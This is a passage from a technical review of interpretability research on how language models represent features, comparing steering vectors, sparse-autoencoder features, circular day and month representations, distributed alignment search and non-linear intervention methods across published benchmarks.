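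Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction is the main component of several more specific sentiment features. Other parts of a model may also compensate when one part changes.

Finally, they used the direction as a steering vector. They had the model continue an enthusiastic film review while adding larger and larger negative multiples of the direction in the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed largely coherent. This is a favourable case for steering because the continuation of a review would normally express an opinion anyway, so the vector only has to change which opinion it expresses.

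### Five hundred concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a much wider range of concepts. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of labels for sparse-autoencoder features and had a language model write example texts with each one. Each method that learns from labels had 144 examples per concept.

In the test, researchers give Google's Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B an ordinary instruction and steer the response towards the concept. Another language model rates the response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a fluent response about the concept scores 0 if it ignores the instruction. For each concept and steering method,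 the researchers choose the best of 14 steering strengths using five instructions and report the score on five others.

Some methods use features from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions. Each feature has one direction for reading its value and another for writing it back.

The table gives averages over two layers in each model. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a method steered better than the autoencoder feature, with ties counting as half.

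| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins over autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA (finetuning) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means (one direction) | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Autoencoder feature (one direction) | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| PCA (one direction) | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
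| Linear probe (one direction) | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a change to its activations within a low-dimensional subspace. Both did better than any fixed direction, but asking for the concept in a prompt worked best.

The probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. Again, the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

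Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction, which it trains both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely when added to the activations. It scored more than twice as high as the difference in means, so much of the weakness of simple steering vectors comes from the choice of direction rather than from using only one. Training the vector only to make the responses more likely was not enough, and that version scored 0.026.

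In the smaller model's earlier layer, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. In the larger model, it scored at most 0.630, while prompting rose to 1.075. A prompted model can include the concept where it fits in the answer, whereas a fixed vector pushes towards it at every token, so the remaining gap doesn't measure how many dimensions are missing. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the vector's strength always made responses follow the instruction less well.

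The poor result for autoencoders depends partly on how researchers choose and label the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with supervision and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark.

### Linguistic features from sparse autoencoders

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for autoencoder features that match linguistic properties. They compiled 99 properties of English and 46 of Chinese, from plural endings to metaphor. For each property, they wrote 50 sentences that had it and 50 minimally edited versions that lacked it. One pair for the linking verb "be" was "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They then looked for features active in the sentences with the property and inactive in those without it.

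To test whether a feature affects the output, they set its value to 10 or to 0 while the model wrote, and GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent. They did the same with randomly chosen features. Let p be the share of texts in which raising the feature made the property more prominent, q the share in which deleting it made the property less prominent, and p₀ and q₀ the same shares for random features. The two effects are

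raising = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀) and deleting = (q − q₀) / q,

and the overall score is their harmonic mean, in per cent. For politeness, raising gives (60 − 32)/(100 − 32), or 41 per cent, and deleting gives (44 − 20)/44, or 55 per cent, so the score is 47.

| Property | Raised (random features) | Deleted (random features) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) | 46.9 |
| Linking verbs | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) | 22.9 |
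| Causality | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) | 8.3 |
| Simile | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) | 6.9 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features have clear causal effects, but only politeness gives convincing results in both directions. With 50 trials per condition, a difference of four percentage points is about two texts. The simile score is also too high, because the measure replaces a negative effect with half its absolute size. Deleting the simile feature worked less well than deleting random features, so its effect was negative. A larger effect in the wrong direction would therefore raise the score.

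Raising the past-tense feature also damaged the text. One sample contained many past-tense verbs but also strings such as "I having me had a". Changing up to four related features at once did not help much. Raising more features lowered the success rate for both similes and politeness. The same happened with random features, which suggests that the text itself was getting worse.

Klerings and colleagues steered tense in 94 per cent of free sentences in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, so the weak past-tense result in LinguaLens does not show that Llama lacks a usable direction for it. The two studies measured success differently. They also used different methods, as Klerings and colleagues fitted their direction to labelled sentences and tuned its strength, while LinguaLens took a feature from an existing dictionary and always set it to 10.

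### When steering goes the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail in many cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis released as a preprint in 2026, measures how often a vector makes the desired answer less likely, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chat model's attitudes and behaviour. For example, one question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and the desired answer is the 10 dollars.

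For each behaviour, Braun recorded the activation vector of Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 250 questions, once with the answer matching the behaviour filled in and once with the other answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two vectors. Braun then added it to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured the change in the log-odds of the matching answer.

The average effect was positive, but the vector had the opposite effect on 29 to 43 per cent of the test questions, depending on the kind of prompt used to make it. This share varied from 3 to 50 per cent between behaviours. For the six behaviours easiest to steer, it averaged between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent. For the six hardest, it was about half, as it would be if the vector's effect were random.

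Two measurements on the training data predicted these differences. One is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which shows how well the pairs agree. When the pairs agreed more, the effects were larger and fewer questions moved the wrong way. Braun found that the rank correlations were statistically significant across the 36 behaviours.

The lengths of the vectors indicate how much the pairs disagree, because averaging shortens vectors only when they point in different directions. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the difference vector of a typical pair was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the hardest it was more than four times as long. If the difference vectors are all about equally long, their average cosine similarity with the average vector is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest.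 Even for the easiest behaviours, a typical pair's vector was therefore about 60 degrees away from the average vector.

The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. It is

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average coordinates of the two classes and s₁ and s₀ their standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and 5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and many examples lie on the wrong side. A higher d′ also went with larger and more reliable effects, and these correlations were significant too.

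Even the behaviours that were hard to steer showed well-separated classes along directions from LDA or a probe. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours linearly, because Braun fitted the directions to 1,000 vectors with 4,096 entries each and measured separation on the same vectors. When vectors have more entries than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

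*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a related result for features from sparse autoencoders. Features whose directions lie close to those of other features tend to be harder to steer with, though the correlation is modest.

Agreement between pairs may predict reliable steering without causing it. Braun also computed vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The differences from these pairs agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to determine the direction for most behaviours, yet the vectors steered no more reliably. The differences probably agreed partly because the instructions changed the wording in the same way for every question about a behaviour.

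The format of the questions may also explain the failures. Suppose the matching answer is "A" in half of the questions and "B" in the other half. If the later layers responded to the vector in the same linear way every time, the vector would always favour the same letter, which would be wrong half the time. To do better, the model has to combine the behaviour with the order of the options, much as in an exclusive-or. The letters also contribute to the disagreement between pairs, because the step from "A" to "B" has opposite signs in the two halves. Braun treats an earlier finding that models favour particular answer tokens as one case of this wider disagreement.

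Grammatical number is easier to control in this respect. A plural subject always takes "are" rather than "is", so even a fixed linear response would shift every sentence in the right direction.

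## Features that need more than one dimension

Steering vectors and one-dimensional swaps both move an activation vector along a straight line. Movement along one line can't reach all of a feature's values if those values form a circle, and researchers have found such circles in language models.

### Two meanings of "linear"

A feature that doesn't fit on one line may still lie in a linear subspace of two or more dimensions, as a place's location would if it were represented by latitude and longitude. A researcher can then find the subspace and swap all the coordinates in it. The feature may also have no subspace of its own, because it shares its directions with other features and only a non-linear step can separate them.

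In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that the definition of a linear representation in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Features are linear in that sense if their vectors add up and scale with the feature's intensity. Olah now uses "linear representation" only for the second claim.

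A feature with several dimensions can be linear in this sense, but its geometry is constrained because scaling a vector can change only the feature's intensity. If the feature's values form a circle around the origin, for example, distance from the origin has to represent intensity, and the angle represents the value. Each value then has its own ray from the origin, which works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Olah therefore argues that most results from probes and steering still hold, because researchers who test for one fixed property still find a direction for it.

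By this account, interpretability research would need few changes if features were multi-dimensional, but would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features broke the rules of adding and scaling.

It is less clear when several directions make up a single feature rather than a group of separate ones. Olah suggests looking for continuity. For example, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature.

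### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a statistical definition. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. Either the groups are independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

or they are never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might meet the first condition, and separate directions for different breeds of dog the second. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible.

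A circle is irreducible. Under any rotation, its two coordinates are dependent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are usually nonzero. Real features rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. They compute the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around any line.

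They then looked for irreducible features in GPT-2 Small by sorting about 25,000 sparse-autoencoder features into 1,000 clusters of similar directions. Three clusters showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In a ranking of the clusters by the two measures, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found circles only for days and months. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

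Models were given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circles. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to do these calculations.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the vector at the name of the day. They fitted a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle, moved the vector to another day's place on the circle, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did, and usually more than replacing only its components along the five directions in which the vectors vary most. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's answer became more likely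 than the old one by an average of 2.58 in log-odds, or about 13 to 1. A plane taken from the autoencoder cluster, which they had found without using this task, gave 2.01. This plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6, it gave 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 left the two answers about equally likely.

They also moved the vector to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, as expected if each day corresponds to a ray from the circle's center.

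The paper was first titled *Not all language model features are linear*, which led to a debate about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues have since clarified that their circles lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace and are non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

### What models do with the circles

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to the training text. How often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this symmetry produces circles in models that learn word vectors from co-occurrence counts, and they also find the predicted shapes in large language models. A circle may therefore reflect how people write about months rather than how the model calculates with them.

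Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving around the circle. When they transplanted the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Transplanting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model complete it with 14, or sometimes 114. The circle is present at the word "August", but at the last token it appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition in layer 18. The circle may therefore only identify the day or month, which is consistent with the interventions on the circle, since they changed the day that entered the calculation.

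Language models' representations of numbers have a more complicated shape, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe as a generalised helix. It combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, they replaced the vector of one number in a sum with the helix's prediction for another number. This raised the score of the answer that matched the new number by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms.

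Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along a circular curve through the average vectors for the seven days of the week. The probability the model assigned to the days shifted from each day to the next in order. When they instead steered in a straight line through the inside of the circle, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

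This suggests a continuous ring, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* for seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The regions where small changes had little effect also extended outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

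Gupta and colleagues also tested for the continuity that Olah suggested looking for. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's vector towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model apparently stores the time of day elsewhere.

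When the day was uncertain, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector stayed near one day's spoke in the plane and moved towards the centre. This fits Olah's picture, in which distance from the centre represents intensity. But by Olah's test of continuity, the circle looks more like seven related features than one. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of separate states, and that days may be a special case because there are only seven.

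### Position stored as size

The clearest example of a feature without its own subspace comes from small recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, so the vector had to store both the tokens and their order.

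The smallest networks use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs, and store its position as the size of its contribution. The obvious linear solution would instead give each position its own subspace. For example, if the first token has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1, the sequence "A, B" becomes A + 0.1B and "B, A" becomes B + 0.1A, where A and B are the tokens' vectors. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes that contribution, and can then read the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer after another.

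Olah's first condition holds because the contributions still add up, but the second fails because making a token's vector longer changes the sequence position it represents instead of its intensity.

Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of changing a stored sequence. The first two swap linear subspaces found with a version of DAS, one using a subspace for each position and the other a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third, the onion intervention, subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

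| Entries in the network's vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, the linear swaps fail almost completely. DAS doesn't seem to be the problem, because it succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input and so could not peel off the layers. The small networks probably learn an onion because they lack space. A separate direction for each combination of nine positions and 30 symbols would require 270 directions, which is a lot for a vector with 64 entries, while an onion needs only 30.

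The onion intervention also works in the largest networks, even though they have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because all the networks let in less of each successive token, a pattern the intervention's scaling can imitate. So the intervention's success doesn't show that a network uses an onion. The evidence that the small networks use one is that the linear swaps failed there.

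Two-valued features could share a direction in the same way, and a linear probe can then fail on a feature that this direction controls. Suppose a model stores two features, a and b, each 1 or −1, in one coordinate, 4a + b. The possible values are −5, −3, 3 and 5. The sign gives a. The feature b is −1 when the coordinate is −5 or 3, and it is 1 when the coordinate is −3 or 5, so no threshold can separate its two values. Yet adding 2 always switches b from −1 to 1 without changing a. A one-dimensional swap also works within a minimal pair, where a stays the same, but a source with a different a would change a as well.

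It isn't known whether large language models use anything like onion representations. Csordás and colleagues studied neither transformers nor natural text, and they point out that these representations only suit information that the network retrieves in a fixed order. They suspect that transformers might still develop something similar, because transformers have to fit many features into a comparatively short vector.

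### The weekend on a circle of days

Most of these examples have many values, such as seven days or a hundred numbers. But a feature with two values can group them, as "weekend" does for days. Engels and colleagues found that the word "weekend" has its own place on the circle of days in Mistral, between Saturday and Sunday.

Suppose a model stores the day of the week only as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with the first axis pointing midway between Saturday and Sunday. Saturday is at (0.90, −0.43) and Sunday at (0.90, 0.43). The other days have first coordinates of 0.22 or less, so one direction, with a threshold of 0.56, is enough to tell weekend days from weekdays.

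Changing it is less straightforward. Here is what happens when each working day receives Saturday's first coordinate.

| Base | Original point | After the swap | Distance from centre | Closest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (0.22, 0.97) | (0.90, 0.97) | 1.33 | Sunday |
| Tuesday | (−0.62, 0.78) | (0.90, 0.78) | 1.19 | Sunday |
| Wednesday | (−1.00, 0.00) | (0.90, 0.00) | 0.90 | Saturday and Sunday |
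| Thursday | (−0.62, −0.78) | (0.90, −0.78) | 1.19 | Saturday |
| Friday | (0.22, −0.97) | (0.90, −0.97) | 1.33 | Saturday |

The answer to "Is it the weekend?" flips every time, but none of the new points is on the circle, so none represents a day. Tuesday's new point lies 15 degrees from Sunday's ray and 36 degrees from Monday's. The new coordinate came from Saturday, and a full swap would have given Saturday, but a model that uses only the angle, as Mistral seemed to, might well treat the point as Sunday. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues found outside the ring make this more plausible.

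The swap therefore controls the binary feature but corrupts the information that the feature was derived from. An experiment that compares only two answers, as CausalGym's score does, would count the swap as a complete success, but asking the model what day tomorrow is would reveal the problem.

A single direction isn't even enough to read some groupings of the days. Suppose a class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A threshold along one direction divides the plane with a straight line, which can only cut the circle into two unbroken arcs. Tuesday and Thursday lie between class days, so no line separates the class days from the other days. Of the 63 ways to divide the seven days into two groups, only 21 consist of two unbroken arcs.

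Unlike in the exclusive-or, the two groups here have different means along the first axis, −0.19 for class days and 0.14 for the others. But the groups are interleaved on that axis, with Wednesday at −1.00, Tuesday and Thursday at −0.62, and Monday and Friday at 0.22. Replacing Tuesday's first coordinate with Wednesday's moves it to (−1.00, 0.78), which is still closer in angle to Tuesday than to any other day.

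Activation vectors have thousands of entries, and the seven days probably differ a little outside the plane. If their average vectors span six dimensions, the maximum for seven points, then for any split of the days into two groups, some direction separates the averages of one group from those of the other. Anthropic's update warns against dismissing such small differences as noise, because a model may need them to tell neighbouring values apart. But a swap along such a direction would have an effect only if the later layers responded to it.

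A model can also represent a useful grouping along a separate direction. Odd and even digits alternate around a circle of ten digits, so no straight line separates them there. But the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe has a component that repeats every two numbers, cos(πa), which is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd.

Whether a single direction can separate groups of values depends on how the values are arranged, not on how many each group contains. In English grammar, for example, "I" and "she" take "was", while "you", "we" and "they" take "were". Number alone doesn't determine the verb, since "you" takes "were" even when it means one person. Suppose a model has one coordinate that is 1 for singular subjects and another that is 1 for "you", and that both are otherwise 0. The first minus the second is 1 for "I" and "she" and at most 0 for the rest, so a single direction is enough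 to separate the two groups.

### Frequency in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how closely the linear structure of factual relations follows the frequency of the facts in the training text. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation from the subject's vector in a middle layer, s, to the final vector that predicts the object by

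o ≈ Ws + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector. They then used this map to edit the subject's vector, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, and recorded how often the edit worked.

The success rate was strongly correlated (0.82) with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). On average, edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training the researchers could follow, how early the relation reached this count made little difference.

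Some relations don't fit a linear map even though the model can give the right answers. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when the prompt included five examples, but the edits worked 44 per cent of the time. A star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model may retrieve these facts non-linearly, but Merullo and colleagues leave open how.

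If frequency has the same effect on grammar, whether a subject is singular or plural should be one of the easiest features to represent linearly, because it matters in a large share of English sentences. Features of rare constructions would be less certain to be linear. But Merullo and colleagues tested only facts, and their matrix W can use many dimensions, so their results don't show that any feature is one-dimensional.

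### Binary features in language

In their survey, Lee and colleagues list the main counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear. These include days, months, numbers, the chemical elements and the position of a token in a recurrent network. None of these is a binary grammatical feature. Lee and colleagues also list gender and plurality as linear.

The closest case to a binary linguistic feature is the token "an" in the last layer of GPT-2 Large. The survey classifies it as a "centroid affinity" representation rather than a direction. The choice between "a" and "an" is binary, but it depends on the sound of the next word, and one token in one layer is weak evidence about features such as number or tense.

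There is weaker evidence elsewhere. Directions from linear probes did relatively poorly in BERT's early layers and on CausalGym's garden-path task with a comma, though a better direction might have worked in each case. So there is no well-established example of a binary grammatical feature that a transformer stores non-linearly, but researchers have tested only a few such features thoroughly enough to detect non-linear storage.

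## Multi-dimensional and non-linear interventions

If a single direction fails to control a feature, a researcher can swap several directions at once or intervene along a curve instead of a straight line. Both methods can control features that a one-dimensional swap cannot. They also give the researcher more freedom to produce the expected output, so success is weaker evidence about how the model works.

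### Rotating and swapping several coordinates

The k-dimensional version of DAS multiplies the activation vector by a rotation matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

new vector = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R f(b) + m ∘ R f(s)].

Here ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, Rᵀ undoes the rotation, and the mask m contains k ones followed by zeros. The intervention is the one-dimensional swap when k = 1 and, for any rotation, the full swap when k equals the length of the vector.

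The researcher has to choose k. For a vector with 1,024 entries, a complete search would mean training DAS 1,024 times. Wu and colleagues avoided this search in their study of Alpaca with a method called Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. It gives the mask a gradual edge instead of a sharp one. For a feature that occupies the first few coordinates, entry i of the mask is roughly

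mᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp((i − c)/β)),

where c is the position of the edge and β its width. If c is 3.5 and β is 1, the first five entries are 0.92, 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. Moving c slightly changes all of them slightly, so gradient descent can adjust it. Training gradually reduces β, and at 0.1 the third entry is 0.99 and the fourth 0.01. Rounding then gives k = 3. The published objective rewards only the right output after the swap, so this k need not be the smallest that works.

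In Alpaca, the rotation matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million, while a single direction has 4,096. Even with this much freedom, the method did not confirm every hypothesis about how Alpaca judges whether a price lies between two limits. Swaps of "above the lower limit" succeeded, but swaps of the midpoint between the limits, or of both limits as a single unit, peaked at about 72 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a random rotation. Because linear swaps of hundreds of dimensions can fail in this way, their successes are some evidence for the hypotheses they test.

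### What else the extra dimensions carry

The two inputs in a CausalGym pair differ in only one feature, so copying extra coordinates from the source brings in little unrelated information, but most pairs of texts differ in many ways. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a swap can change one attribute and leave the others alone. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and intervened at the last token of the name. For example, swapping the continent from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

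Each score is the average of how often a swap changed the intended attribute and how often it left the others unchanged. A perfect full swap would score about 50, because it would always change the intended attribute but rarely preserve the others. The table shows the scores on names and prompts that were not used to fit the methods.

| What is swapped | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
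| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from an adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Using more dimensions generally changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed other attributes more. The best method, in the last row, adds a penalty for changing other attributes. It scored highly with only about 4 per cent of the dimensions, or roughly 160.

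Some attributes remained entangled under all five supervised methods. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the model stores the knowledge.

*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, combines questions about cities from RAVEL with arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks. Its version of DAS learns a subspace for each feature, while the alternatives learn which neurons, principal components or autoencoder features to swap. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS did better than the alternatives on every feature, averaged over layers.

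Researchers could then submit improved methods to the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two entries from Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, who added non-linear steps to DAS. One entry passes the features through tanh, a function that compresses large values, and the other adds a small MLP. The table shows the percentage of swaps that gave the expected answer at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

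| Feature | Full swap | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 62 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Carried one in an addition | 45 | 65 | 65 | – |
| Order of the answers in multiple choice | 68 | 91 | – | 94 |

The full swap does worst because it copies everything else along with the carried one. In 27 + 64, for example, removing the carried one should change the answer from 91 to 81, but a full swap with 18 + 11, which has no carried one, also brings in the digits of that sum.

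The non-linear versions did clearly better on cities, but this doesn't show that Llama stores those attributes non-linearly. Hirlimann and colleagues used the MLP only during training, so it may just have helped the search find a better subspace. The MLP also did no better than tanh alone on cities. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the feature themselves, and they call for more controls.

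### Steering along a curve

Steering can also follow a curve. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) find the curve with a kernel method, which in effect adds products of entries to each vector before looking for a direction. For a vector (x, y), the simplest version gives (x², √2·xy, y²). The dot product of two of these longer vectors equals the square of the original dot product, so a computer can work with them without constructing them.

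A straight line in the longer space can correspond to a curve in the original one. For example, if two inputs each take the value −1 or 1, their product is −1 exactly when they differ. This product is a coordinate of the longer space, so a single direction there separates the exclusive-or, which no single direction in the original space can do.

Curveball steering applies PCA in this higher-dimensional space and takes the difference between the two class means. At each new token, it converts the model's activation vector to the PCA coordinates, moves it in a straight line along this difference, and converts it back. Converting back is only approximate, so the method also adds back the part of the original vector that the coordinates don't capture.

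The researchers compared this with adding the ordinary difference in means in two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table show the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behaviour. The last four rows show the increase in a score from 0 to 100 that another language model gave to free-form answers. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

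| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-aware | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering outperformed straight steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, did worse in five and tied in one. Seven of the ten better results were on the multiple-choice questions. On free-form answers in Llama, curved steering did better only for sadness, and its effect for rudeness was less than a third that of straight steering.

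Part of Curveball's advantage over straight steering may come from a weak baseline. The difference in means, which served as that baseline, barely moved Phi's multiple-choice answers. In AxBench, a better-trained single direction steered more than twice as well as the difference in means.

Raval and colleagues attribute the advantage to curvature. On artificial data from the surface of a sphere, the two methods performed about equally well when the surface was nearly flat, but straight steering did much worse when the surface was strongly curved. For the real models, they trained networks that compress activation vectors into a few coordinates and rebuild the vectors from those coordinates. They divided the length of the shortest path between two vectors by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates, and found many ratios well above 1. But even a linear network that doubled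 all lengths would give a ratio of 2, so a high ratio alone is not evidence of curvature.

Curveball steering also has practical drawbacks. It needs two conversions for every generated token, and the researchers used 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations per data set. They did not test grammatical features or models with more than 4 billion parameters.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) lets the size and direction of the change depend on the context. It trains small additions to the attention matrices on preferred and rejected responses for many concepts. The additions stay fixed after training, but their effect on the activation vectors varies with the text. On AxBench, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting in all six models tested, including 1.51 against 1.05 in Gemma-2-2B. But it is closer to fine-tuning than to changing one feature, because it alters the model's weights and gives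 the model the concept along with the instruction. Its success is therefore little evidence about where a model stores a concept or how many dimensions the concept needs.

### Why an unrestricted map always works

The most general version of DAS would allow any invertible map, which is any rule that gives each activation vector new coordinates and can recover the vector from them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this goes too far. Some such map can match any network to any algorithm, meaning that every swap of one of the algorithm's intermediate values changes the network's answer exactly as it would change the algorithm's. Their proof assumes the following:

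- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons for all the algorithm's steps, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

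A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network reads one of four subjects, "man", "woman", "men" or "women", and correctly chooses "is" or "are". Someone proposes an absurd algorithm for this, which records the subject's gender, then gives the right verb if the record matches the subject and the wrong verb if it doesn't. Without an intervention, the record always matches, so the algorithm is always right. But if a researcher copies the recorded gender from a run on "woman" into a run on "man", the verb should change to "are".

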